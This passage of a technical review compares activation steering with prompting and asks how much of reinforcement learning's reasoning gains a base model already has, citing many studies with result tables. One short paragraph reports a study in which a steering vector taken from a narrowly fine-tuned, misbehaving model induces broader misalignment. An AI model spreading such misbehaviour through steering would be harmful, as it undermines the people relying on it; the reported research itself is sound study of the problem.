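| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Steering matches prompting on broad traits, but on exact wording, a vector computed as the difference between average activations does no better than no steering. Averaging probably explains much of this, because an attitude affects most of the tokens in an answer, while a word that appears once in a hundred tokens contributes only about a hundredth of the average. Training the vector narrows the gap, but on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the trained vector still scored only about 1.0 on exact wording, compared with 3.1 and 2.7 for prompting.

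Subbiah and colleagues found a similar pattern among their 36 writing traits. Bullet points and a formal tone were among the easiest to steer, while rhyme and screenplay style were among the hardest. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, so pushing every token equally is a poor way to produce it. Many vectors also had a weaker effect when the model wrote emails and summaries than when it answered the kind of short questions used to make them.

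Combining several steering vectors weakened the traits further, though better vectors may reduce this problem. *First-Order Steering* (2026) derives its vectors from trained weight changes and reports more accurate control of combined behaviours than existing steering methods.

Prompting isn't always better than steering at meeting precise requirements. Zhu and Zhu found that prompting worked well for getting models to box the final answer to a mathematics problem, but steering worked better for getting them to write it in plain text. They suggest that the models tend to box such answers anyway, so an instruction to use plain text has to overcome that tendency.

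### Imitating a prompt token by token

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, examined what a successful prompt does to the activations. They ran the same answer through a model with and without the instruction that had produced it, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. In Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to flatter the user shifted some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. Their method keeps a single direction v in each steered layer but sets the strength separately for each token:

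h + α · max(0, w·h + c) · v.

α is the overall strength, and training determines w, c and v. One version trains them to reproduce the activations that the prompt produces. Another trains them only to make the answer the model gives when prompted more likely, which usually worked better on instructions about format. The table shows how often models followed these instructions with the second version. "Fixed" means the same change to the activations at every token.

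| Format instructions followed (%) | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Fixed, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Token by token, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Fixed, every layer | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| Token by token, every layer | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

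At a single layer, varying the strength made the difference between almost no effect and the model following more than half the instructions. Heyman and Vandeputte didn't tune the overall strength in this test, which may have made the fixed vectors less effective. Some instructions also contain a number, such as how many sections to write. With one direction for each type of instruction, a vector can steer the model toward writing sections but can't specify how many.

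For personality traits, a fixed change to the activations was about as effective as a variable one on two of the three models tested, when vectors were trained at every layer to imitate the prompt's activations. On AxBench, steering token by token at every layer scored 0.871 with the 2B model and 1.120 with the 9B model, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. But the training data came from prompts that already worked, so this method reproduces and sometimes strengthens what a prompt can elicit.

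### What a fixed vector can carry

Adding a fixed vector to a model's activations can give it a disposition or a style, or switch it between behaviours it already has. For some dispositions, fine-tuning does little more than add such a vector. Wang, Engels and colleagues used LoRA to train Gemma 3 12B to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, in made-up scenarios. They examined what LoRA added to the activations at twenty tokens from a training example and twenty from a description of the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all forty additions lay along the same line. A vector trained directly did as well as LoRA at making the model identify itself as risky or safe.

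Unwanted dispositions can transfer in the same way. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) starts with a model in which fine-tuning on a narrow task has caused much wider misbehaviour. The steering vector is the average difference between that model's activations and the base model's on the same prompts. Steering with this vector can induce the wider misbehaviour.

A vector can also connect a new name to something the model already knows. Wang, Engels and colleagues gave Gemma the distances and directions from a place called "City 12345" to real cities. A trained vector, added only at the tokens of that name, let the model identify the city and answer questions about it using facts already in the weights.

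None of these studies put many separate facts into one fixed vector. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 8 kilobytes, enough to store a couple of hundred short sentences. But the software adds the whole vector whatever the question is, so later layers would have to pick out the relevant fact. If each fact had its own vector, something would have to choose the right one based on the input. A weight matrix can do this because its output depends on its input.

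Steering also has trouble with tasks that require different operations on different inputs. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested *task vectors*, which are activations taken from the end of a prompt with worked examples and inserted into a prompt without any. With Llama-7B, one vector turned lower-case letters into capitals 91% of the time, and another did the reverse 99% of the time. A vector for swapping the case of any letter worked only 55% of the time, although the model scored 100% when its prompt contained ten examples.

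Dong and colleagues explain this by arguing that a task vector acts like a single worked example. In a simplified transformer, one example gives a rule of the form y = (a·x)u, whose outputs all lie along the direction u. If the rule turns x into y and y back into x, both must lie along u, and this works only if y = x or y = −x. The exceptions they found fit the theory. Copying letters (y = x) worked 98% of the time, and finding antonyms (roughly y = −x) worked 73% of the time.

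The experiment used an older model, and the vectors came from prompts rather than training. The trigger experiment with Gemma shows that a trained vector can sometimes handle a condition. But Llama-7B could already swap cases when it saw examples, so the vector failed to elicit a procedure that the weights already supported. Installing a new procedure is harder, and none of these experiments shows a fixed vector doing it.

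## Reasoning: how much of reinforcement learning's gain can be had without it

Reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers trains a model on its own attempts, so every solution it rewards is one the model could already write. Yet it is the training most often credited with giving models new reasoning procedures. Since 2025, researchers have therefore been asking how close a base model can come to its RL-trained copy by other means.

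### How checked answers change the weights

RL repeatedly samples answers from the model, scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and makes the correct ones more probable. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem, often eight or sixteen, and weights each answer by (r − m)/s, where r is its score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. A positive weight makes the answer's tokens more probable, and a negative weight makes them less probable. If two answers out of eight are correct, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same weight, so if an answer is correct by luck, any mistaken steps in it also become more probable.

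If all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the mean and the problem contributes nothing to the update. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that training therefore gets no signal from the problems that most require new reasoning.

### Many attempts from the base model

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues tested whether RL-trained models can solve problems that their base models can't. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with RL-trained versions that other groups had released. Both models in each pair received the same prompts, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem on the smallest tests.

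The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and visual problems gave similar results.

The two models also solved largely the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, and the model it started from solved 19 of these.

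Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems. They tested it on 821 other problems from the same collection and on MATH500. The table gives the percentage solved.

| GRPO steps | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
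| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model find its existing solutions more often, teaches it no new ones, and gradually makes it lose some old ones. The evidence that base models catch up when given enough attempts is strong, but the loss of old solutions depends on how long training lasts. After 150 steps, the trained model solved seven fewer of the new problems than the base model within 256 attempts, but five more of the MATH500 problems. Yue and colleagues also compared six RL algorithms, and the models trained with three of them solved slightly more of the new problems within 256 attempts than the base model did.

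### Guesses, training length and the value of one answer

Some of the base model's successes on the AIME could be lucky guesses, since random guessing would find the right answer to 23% of problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the responses that reached the right answer on the hardest problems, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that the base model could guess without reasoning, the base model had a sound solution to five of six and the RL-trained model to four of six.

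*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) takes a less favourable view of base models. It counts a correct answer only if another language model also judges the reasoning sound. In manual checks, the base model Qwen2.5-32B often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. Its RL-trained version still scored well under the strictest judging. But in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), a manual check of random outputs found valid reasoning behind most correct answers. Guessing probably inflates the base models' AIME scores at large k, but it can't explain the programming results, since a program is very unlikely to pass all its unit tests by chance.

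Another objection is that the RL runs were too short to teach anything new. In Yue and colleagues' own run, longer training made pass@256 worse, but the model made about 230 attempts at each problem (about 29 passes of eight attempts). If success rates had stayed constant, a problem solved in 1% of attempts would have had a 90% chance of producing at least one success to reward, and a problem solved in 0.1% of attempts only a 21% chance.

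*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable, but a growing number of others stopped being solvable, so the gains were not visible in the total number of solvable problems. That total doesn't always fall. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked OLMo-2-1B from step 200 to step 2,600 of its RL training. Its score on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256. The second increase is only three problems out of 128, but there was no sign that the range of problems the model could solve had narrowed.

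When a model's coverage narrows, much of the loss may come from how it starts its answers. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. They chose it because a program can list every solution, and they grouped the solutions by first number and operation. After 275 steps of RL, Qwen2.5-3B reached solutions from rarely used groups in 1.8% of attempts when it chose its own opening, and in 21.2% when the researchers wrote the opening for it. The checkpoint from step 50 reached them in only 11.3% of attempts when given the opening. RL had made the model better at finishing these solutions but much less likely to start them.

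The same experiment shows that base models don't always catch up. The untrained Qwen2.5-3B solved 22.8% of the puzzles within 256 attempts, compared with 59.6% after 50 steps of training and 38.5% after 275. Fewer than 3% of the untrained model's answers were in a valid format, so much of the early gain may have come from learning the format.

A base model's success after 256 attempts is also of little use to someone who needs one answer and can't check it. On 120 AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base needed four attempts and a perfect checker (20.8%) to match a single attempt by its RL-trained copy (19.8%). *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that wide coverage matters on problems where a correct answer is possible but isn't the model's most likely one, because retries, reranking and search can find it. Losing those rare solutions matters to a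 programmer with good unit tests, who could otherwise identify them.

### Borrowing the trained model's choices

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues examined which parts of an answer account for the gain from RL. They ran the base model and its RL-trained copy side by side on the 120 AIME problems, comparing the two models' most probable next tokens at each position. If the tokens matched, they sampled from the base model as usual, and if not, they used the RL model's token.

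The two preferences differed at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens in an average answer of 6,200. Using the RL model's token at those positions raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the RL model. That is about 90% of the gain, with a 95% interval of 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the method recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

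A few borrowed tokens have such a large effect because the base model continues from them. Its answers averaged about 3,200 tokens without the borrowed tokens and nearly twice that with them.

Every answer written this way began with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word. Zhang and colleagues tested how much that word contributes by forcing the base model to start with it and then write the rest alone. They also used fixed rules to insert "Wait" and the word fragment "Re", which the RL model often uses when it stops to check its work.

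| What wrote the answer | Correct with one attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| The same, plus the base model's own top token where the models disagree | 14.7 |
| Base model, with the RL model's top token where they disagree | 18.4 |
| RL model | 19.3 |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by rule | 4.5 |
| Base model, with "Wait" and "Re" inserted by rule | 2.3 |

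The opening word recovers about a third of the gain. This estimate is rough because starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's score varied between 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run. The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points. Part of that increase comes from always taking a top token instead of sampling, but most depends on using the RL model's choice.

The later choices are hard to copy with rules. In a set of successful answers, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and fewer than 3% involved the opening word or reflective words such as "Wait". The "Wait" rule applied whenever the base model started a section heading after a formula, whether or not anything needed checking. Another rule forced "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens. All 282 answers with six or more of these insertions were wrong,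 although the RL model writes "Wait" nearly six times per answer.

Borrowing tokens also keeps more of the base model's variety. The table below gives the percentage of the 120 problems solved within k attempts. These results come from a separate, larger run, so the one-attempt scores differ slightly from those above.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
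| Base model | 10.3 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| RL model | 19.8 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Borrowed tokens | 19.0 | 29.7 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

With 256 attempts, the base model matches the RL model, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Borrowing tokens beats the RL model by about six points at 256 attempts, with an interval of 0.8 to 11.0. It leads the base model by a similar amount, but this lead is less certain because the interval just includes zero. Mixing whole answers from the two models doesn't have the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues took 92% of the answers from the RL model and the rest from the base model, the mixture solved 61.5%.

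In the experiment, most of the gain came from a small share of the tokens, but the method still depends on RL training. The software has to run the finished RL model at every position to find out where the two models disagree and what to write there.

### What the base model can do with simple help

Forcing an opening word requires no trained model while the answer is being written. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) found another useful opening by training steering vectors with RL. They added one vector after each layer, kept all the model's weights frozen, and adjusted the vectors through the same cycle of sampling and scoring. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

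| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, temperature 1 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Untrained, always the most probable token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| RL-trained vectors, temperature 1 | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| RL on all the weights, temperature 1 | 43.8 | 26.4 |

The vectors recovered at least 95% of the gain from full RL at the same temperature. But much of that gain is available without training. For Llama, always taking the most probable token accounts for 9.8 of the 14.7 points.

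Sinii and colleagues also trained vectors for single layers. In Qwen, the vector for the last layer mostly made "To" more probable as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, with either random sampling or greedy decoding. With the added word and greedy decoding, the untrained model reached about 35%, compared with 43.8% after full RL. For Llama, the equivalent word was "Step", and the last layer's vector accounted for much less of the gain.

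A large gain can also come from putting answers in the required format. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, graded Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct both strictly, requiring the correct answer to be inside a set marker, and leniently, accepting it without the marker. A short RL run raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the lenient score rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, which is within the margin of error. After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, the lenient score reached 40.8%, so longer training did more than improve the format.

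Worked examples in the prompt can sometimes do nearly as well as RL. In Du and colleagues' tests, adding examples raised a base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, while RL raised it to 76.0%, so the examples achieved 97% of RL's gain. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2% and RL raised it to 61.4%, so the examples achieved only 36% of the gain. Adding examples to the RL-trained model's prompt lowered its scores on both tests. Power sampling also came closer to RL on some easier tests than on the AIME.

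Du and colleagues then found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before RL but solved after it. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once.

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by the base model (%) | 23.5 | 60 | 78 | 91 | 97 | 100 |

This is good evidence that, on these problems, RL made the model succeed more consistently where it could already succeed sometimes. But the base model was already right in nearly a quarter of its attempts, so the result doesn't establish what RL does on problems that the base model almost never solves.

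### How small the trained change can be

If RL mostly brings out abilities that are already there, a very small change to the weights might be enough. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested this with a method called TinyLoRA. An ordinary rank-1 LoRA still trains millions of parameters in a model of this size. TinyLoRA changes each weight matrix W to

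W + UΣ(v1P1 + … + vuPu)V^T.

U, Σ and V come from W and describe its strongest directions. The matrices P1 to Pu are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the numbers v1 to vu. Many weight matrices can share these numbers, so the whole model can have as few as a handful of trained numbers.

Training just 13 parameters with RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. At 16 bits each, 13 parameters hold only 208 bits, so the model's original weights must already have supported nearly all of the ability that training brought out.

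The size of the gain depends on the test conditions. In a second set of experiments, with a different training and evaluation set-up, the untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raised the score to 91.8%. Some of the original 15-point gain may therefore reflect the prompt or the answer format. Harder tests left more room for improvement. The average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, to 53.2% with 196, and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion. Training 13 parameters therefore gave about two-thirds of the gain from training all of them, and training 196 gave 87%.

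Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. One possible reason Morris and colleagues mention is that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Their results cover only mathematics.

Supervised fine-tuning worked much less well at this size, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. It needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning has to fit all the details of a written solution's wording, including many that have nothing to do with correctness. RL gets at most one bit of reward per attempt, but that bit is about correctness, and features that don't affect correctness tend to cancel out over many attempts.

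That explanation remains a hypothesis, and the two methods also trained on different solutions. The supervised runs used solutions that the model hadn't written, while RL used the model's own. Fine-tuning a tiny adapter on the model's own correct answers would help separate the effect of the reward from the effect of unfamiliar wording. As the marble problem showed, training on self-written solutions can make a model much more reliable.

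### Finding the right small change

Thirteen 16-bit numbers have 2^208 possible settings, and nobody knew in advance which would work. In each GSM8K run, Morris and colleagues went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts per problem, checking 90,000 attempts in total. They repeated this with seven learning rates. Much of the gain was elicitation, but finding the change that produced it required RL.

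Knowing which parts of a model matter doesn't remove the need for this search. Du and colleagues identified a small set of internal features that the RL-trained 1.5-billion-parameter model relied on for arithmetic. Removing them cut its lenient GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%. But forcing the same features to be active in the base model raised accuracy by only about 6 points, compared with about 34 from RL. During generation, these features stayed active in the RL model but faded in the base model, which suggests that when they are active matters as well as how strongly.

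The best way to find a tiny weight change may be to train a larger one first and then imitate it. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used RL to train a rank-64 LoRA on Qwen3.5-4B. They then trained a TinyLoRA version to imitate the LoRA model, which scored each token the TinyLoRA model wrote. On mathematics, this gave about 10% higher training rewards than applying RL directly to the TinyLoRA for the same number of steps, not counting the steps spent training the LoRA. After they also rounded the TinyLoRA's numbers to five possible values, it kept 84–97% of the LoRA model's accuracy across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The result compressed nearly 15,000 times further than the original LoRA.

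## Skills that appeared only after training

RL mostly makes a base model succeed more often on problems it already solves occasionally. Better evidence that training can add a skill comes from distillation, where the solutions come from another model, and from RL on tasks that the model never solved before training.

### Distillation compared with RL

Distillation made Qwen3-8B much more successful on the divisor problem. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of such a gain steering can reproduce. It covers nine pairs of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, each a base model and a version trained to reason at length. Four of the trained models came from RL, four from distillation from DeepSeek R1, and the ninth, QwQ-32B, from supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples followed by RL.

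For each pair, they built a hybrid:

1. They averaged the trained model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning, and used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step.
2. They ran the trained model's answers through the base model and marked the positions where the two models preferred different next tokens.
3. For each category, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to choose the trained model's token at those positions. A small network learned how strongly to apply it.
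4. On new problems, the base model writes the answer. Where the two models disagree, the trained model's activations pick a category, and the software adds that category's vector to the base model's activations.

The base model's weights never change, but the trained model has to run alongside to decide when to steer.

On three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the RL-trained models. The paper reports 11% for the distilled models, but its detailed results give that average only if QwQ is counted as distilled. The average for the four purely distilled models is 8.5%.

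The fairest comparison is at 32 billion parameters, because all three trained models started from Qwen2.5-32B and finished with similar scores. The table shows their results on MATH500.

| Trained model | Base (%) | Hybrid (%) | Trained (%) | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (RL) | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% | 12% |
| R1-Distill (distillation) | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% | 23% |
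| QwQ (both) | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% | 23% |

On GSM8K, the hybrids recovered 94%, 32% and 29% of the gap, in the same order. Across all sizes, they steered 5–12% of tokens for RL-trained models and 12–24% for distilled ones. The distilled pairs did worse despite more steering.

Venhoff and colleagues checked the method on two of the RL pairs, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap in both. Choosing the category at random cut recovery to 20–28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the models worse than the unsteered base models, with recoveries of −28% and −13%. Randomising both the vectors and the categories gave −8% and −1%. Steering at random positions gave −8% for the small model and 28% for the large one.

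They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, whereas distillation teaches new steps. But they acknowledge that recovery could instead be low for distilled models because the vectors for those models were poor. Those vectors did fit their training data less well. Neither the control runs nor the test scores show which explanation is right. The control runs covered only RL pairs. As for the scores, Yue and colleagues found that a base model can solve nearly all of MATH500 given enough attempts, so a distilled model can score 97% without solving much that a base model never could.

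The case that training installed new skills is strongest for the smaller models. The hybrids recovered none of the gap for the distilled models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, but nearly 20% for those with 14 and 32 billion. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation* found a similar divide between small and large models trained on a few reasoning traces. Yet full distillation raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 66.5% to 93.4% on MATH500. If a skill appears after extensive training on demonstrations, but not after steering or training on a few examples, the extensive training probably installed it.

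### A direction the base model doesn't act on

Distillation can also build on something the base model already represents. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They collected 300 reasoning traces from a distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B and ran them through the base model. They then computed a steering vector by subtracting the base model's average activations from its activations 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking point.

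Adding this vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, a sign of backtracking. Adding it to the base model had no such effect. A vector computed from the distilled model's own activations pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction) and didn't make the base model backtrack either.

The vector doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract that the distilled model has learned to respond to by backtracking. The representation was already in the base model, but distillation seems to have linked it to backtracking. However, Ward and colleagues studied only one pair of models, and the vector's direction is often active when no backtracking follows. The base model was also processing text written by the distilled model, so the experiment doesn't show that the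 same signal arises at useful moments in the base model's own reasoning.

### RL on puzzles the model never solved

Installing a skill with RL is harder because there are no demonstrations to copy. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested whether it can be done, using puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a string of coloured tape. The player builds a factory from parts that read and remove the first colour or add a colour to the end. The factory must accept some robots and reject others. The researchers invented a text language for describing these factories, so no model could have seen solutions in it during pretraining.

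The experiments focused on puzzles in which a factory must accept any tape containing a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning on 742 other puzzles of this kind, it solved all 100.

Ordinary RL failed because it rewarded only factories that passed every test, and none did. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding each factory for the fraction of tests it passed. If three attempts pass 20% of the tests and a fourth passes 60%, the fourth gets a weight of +1.73 and the others −0.58.

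With partial credit alone, the reward stopped rising after about 100 steps, and fewer than one attempt in 10,000 passed every test. This may be because a factory can earn partial credit without being close to correct. For instance, a factory that rejects every robot passes all the tests where rejection is the right answer.

The researchers then switched this partly trained model to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded, and then the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Each step used 768 attempts, so the model made about 346,000 attempts before the rise. If 0.1% of these had succeeded, about half the steps would have included at least one success to reward.

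Training first on easier puzzles could replace the partial credit, depending on the kind of puzzle. Puzzles about matching colour patterns led to near-complete success on the target puzzles, but equally difficult puzzles that treat the colours as binary digits did not. On PREPEND, a harder type of puzzle, partial credit rose slightly and then stalled, and the model never passed all the tests.

### What 0 out of 128 proves

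The 0% score covers 100 puzzles with 128 attempts at each, so it is stronger evidence than 128 failures on a single problem. With no successes in 12,800 attempts, the average success rate is at most about 0.023%, at 95% confidence.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) asks whether complete solutions appear often enough to find within a feasible number of attempts, rather than whether the rate is exactly zero. Li and Liu use a similar standard, accessible support. By Qu's standard, training installed the ability to solve these puzzles if the limit is 128 attempts, but perhaps not if it is a million.

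Sun and colleagues explained the puzzle language in their prompt but gave only one very simple factory as an example. All the target puzzles follow the same template, so adding a solved one to the prompt might have helped the model solve the rest. The 0% score therefore shows that repeated sampling with that prompt failed, but not that the weights had to change.

### Combining known functions

A model can fail at a task even when it can do every part. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied this with 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing vowels or repeated letters. They gave the functions meaningless names, such as func_16, and taught them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning. They then trained copies of the model further in different ways and tested them on combinations of functions not used in that training.

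| Second stage of training | Two functions (% correct) | Three functions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct two-function answers | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| RL on two-function problems | 64 | 27 |

RL on two-function problems also raised accuracy on four-function problems from 1% to about 15%. The starting model didn't catch up on the harder problems when given more attempts. On five-function problems, a model trained by RL on both single functions and pairs led it by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024.

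RL on pairs also changed the model's mistakes on three-function problems. Before training, more than half of its failures came from ignoring the combination, for example by applying just one function. After training, the model no longer did this, and its most common error was getting an individual function wrong.

The skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number. Accuracy on puzzles with three numbers rose from 17% to 35%, although the RL had used only string problems. A model that hadn't first learned the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

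These results are good evidence that RL taught the model to combine functions within a single answer, but weaker evidence that the weights had to change. The copy trained on single functions got about 90% of them right, so a user could ask it for one function at a time and feed each output into the next question. If errors were independent, this would solve about 73% of three-function problems, compared with 27% for RL on pairs.

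In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) raise the further problem that Llama's pretraining may already have included many examples of combining operations. The first stage of fine-tuning, which used about 116,000 single-function answers, may also have taught the model to apply one function and stop. In that case, some of RL's gain came from undoing that habit.

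Studies disagree about whether RL can teach composition from scratch. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that could do each part of a problem improved from RL on problems with three to five parts only if its earlier supervised fine-tuning had included two-part examples. This may differ from Yuan and colleagues' result because they trained on two-part problems, which their model sometimes solved by itself.

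Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, also credit supervised fine-tuning. In their program-writing tasks, a handful of examples that no shortcut could solve taught the models composition, but ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts did not. RL preserved the skill but did not extend it to longer combinations. They tested Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B.

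There is more agreement that practising the parts separately isn't enough. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL on separate mathematical skills rarely carried over to problems that needed two of them together. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the second depended on the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%.

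### Models with known pretraining

Researchers can rule out hidden pretraining examples by training a model from scratch. Abdulsalam and colleagues did this with a small transformer that rewrites strings of letters using fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c". In pretraining, they showed it only one rule at a time. They then used RL to reward it for reducing a string to a given letter within 256 tokens. Some strings were too long to reduce within that limit by applying one rule at a time.

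At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the model solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model can turn "bae" into "a" in one step. The researchers could check every step against the rules, so they know that these merged steps were valid and that pretraining had not included them.

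The token limit made these problems impossible for the pretrained model. With more tokens, it might have reached the same answers by applying one rule at a time. RL therefore taught it a shorter procedure, but the experiment doesn't show that the pretrained model would have failed with a higher limit.

Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers helped at first, but the gains levelled off because the model produced many invalid steps. These steps arose because the method trains the model to copy everything in a successful answer, including the mistakes. GRPO also trains on failed attempts. If two of eight attempts succeed, GRPO gives each success a weight of +1.73 and each failure a weight of −0.58. An invalid shortcut that appears in one success and five failures then has a total weight of about −1.2, so it becomes less likely. Fine-tuning on the successes alone would make it more likely.

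The pretraining data still mattered. RL produced few merged steps when shortening moves had mostly appeared there singly instead of in runs, and raising the moves' overall frequency did not make up for this.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the main test on Qwen3-4B, using logic circuits with made-up gate names. They first fine-tuned the model to remove one gate at a time. It then solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fitted within the token limit, but very few of the longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, within 16 attempts. It also correctly applied, on 7 of 9 circuits, a merged step that training had neither shown nor required.

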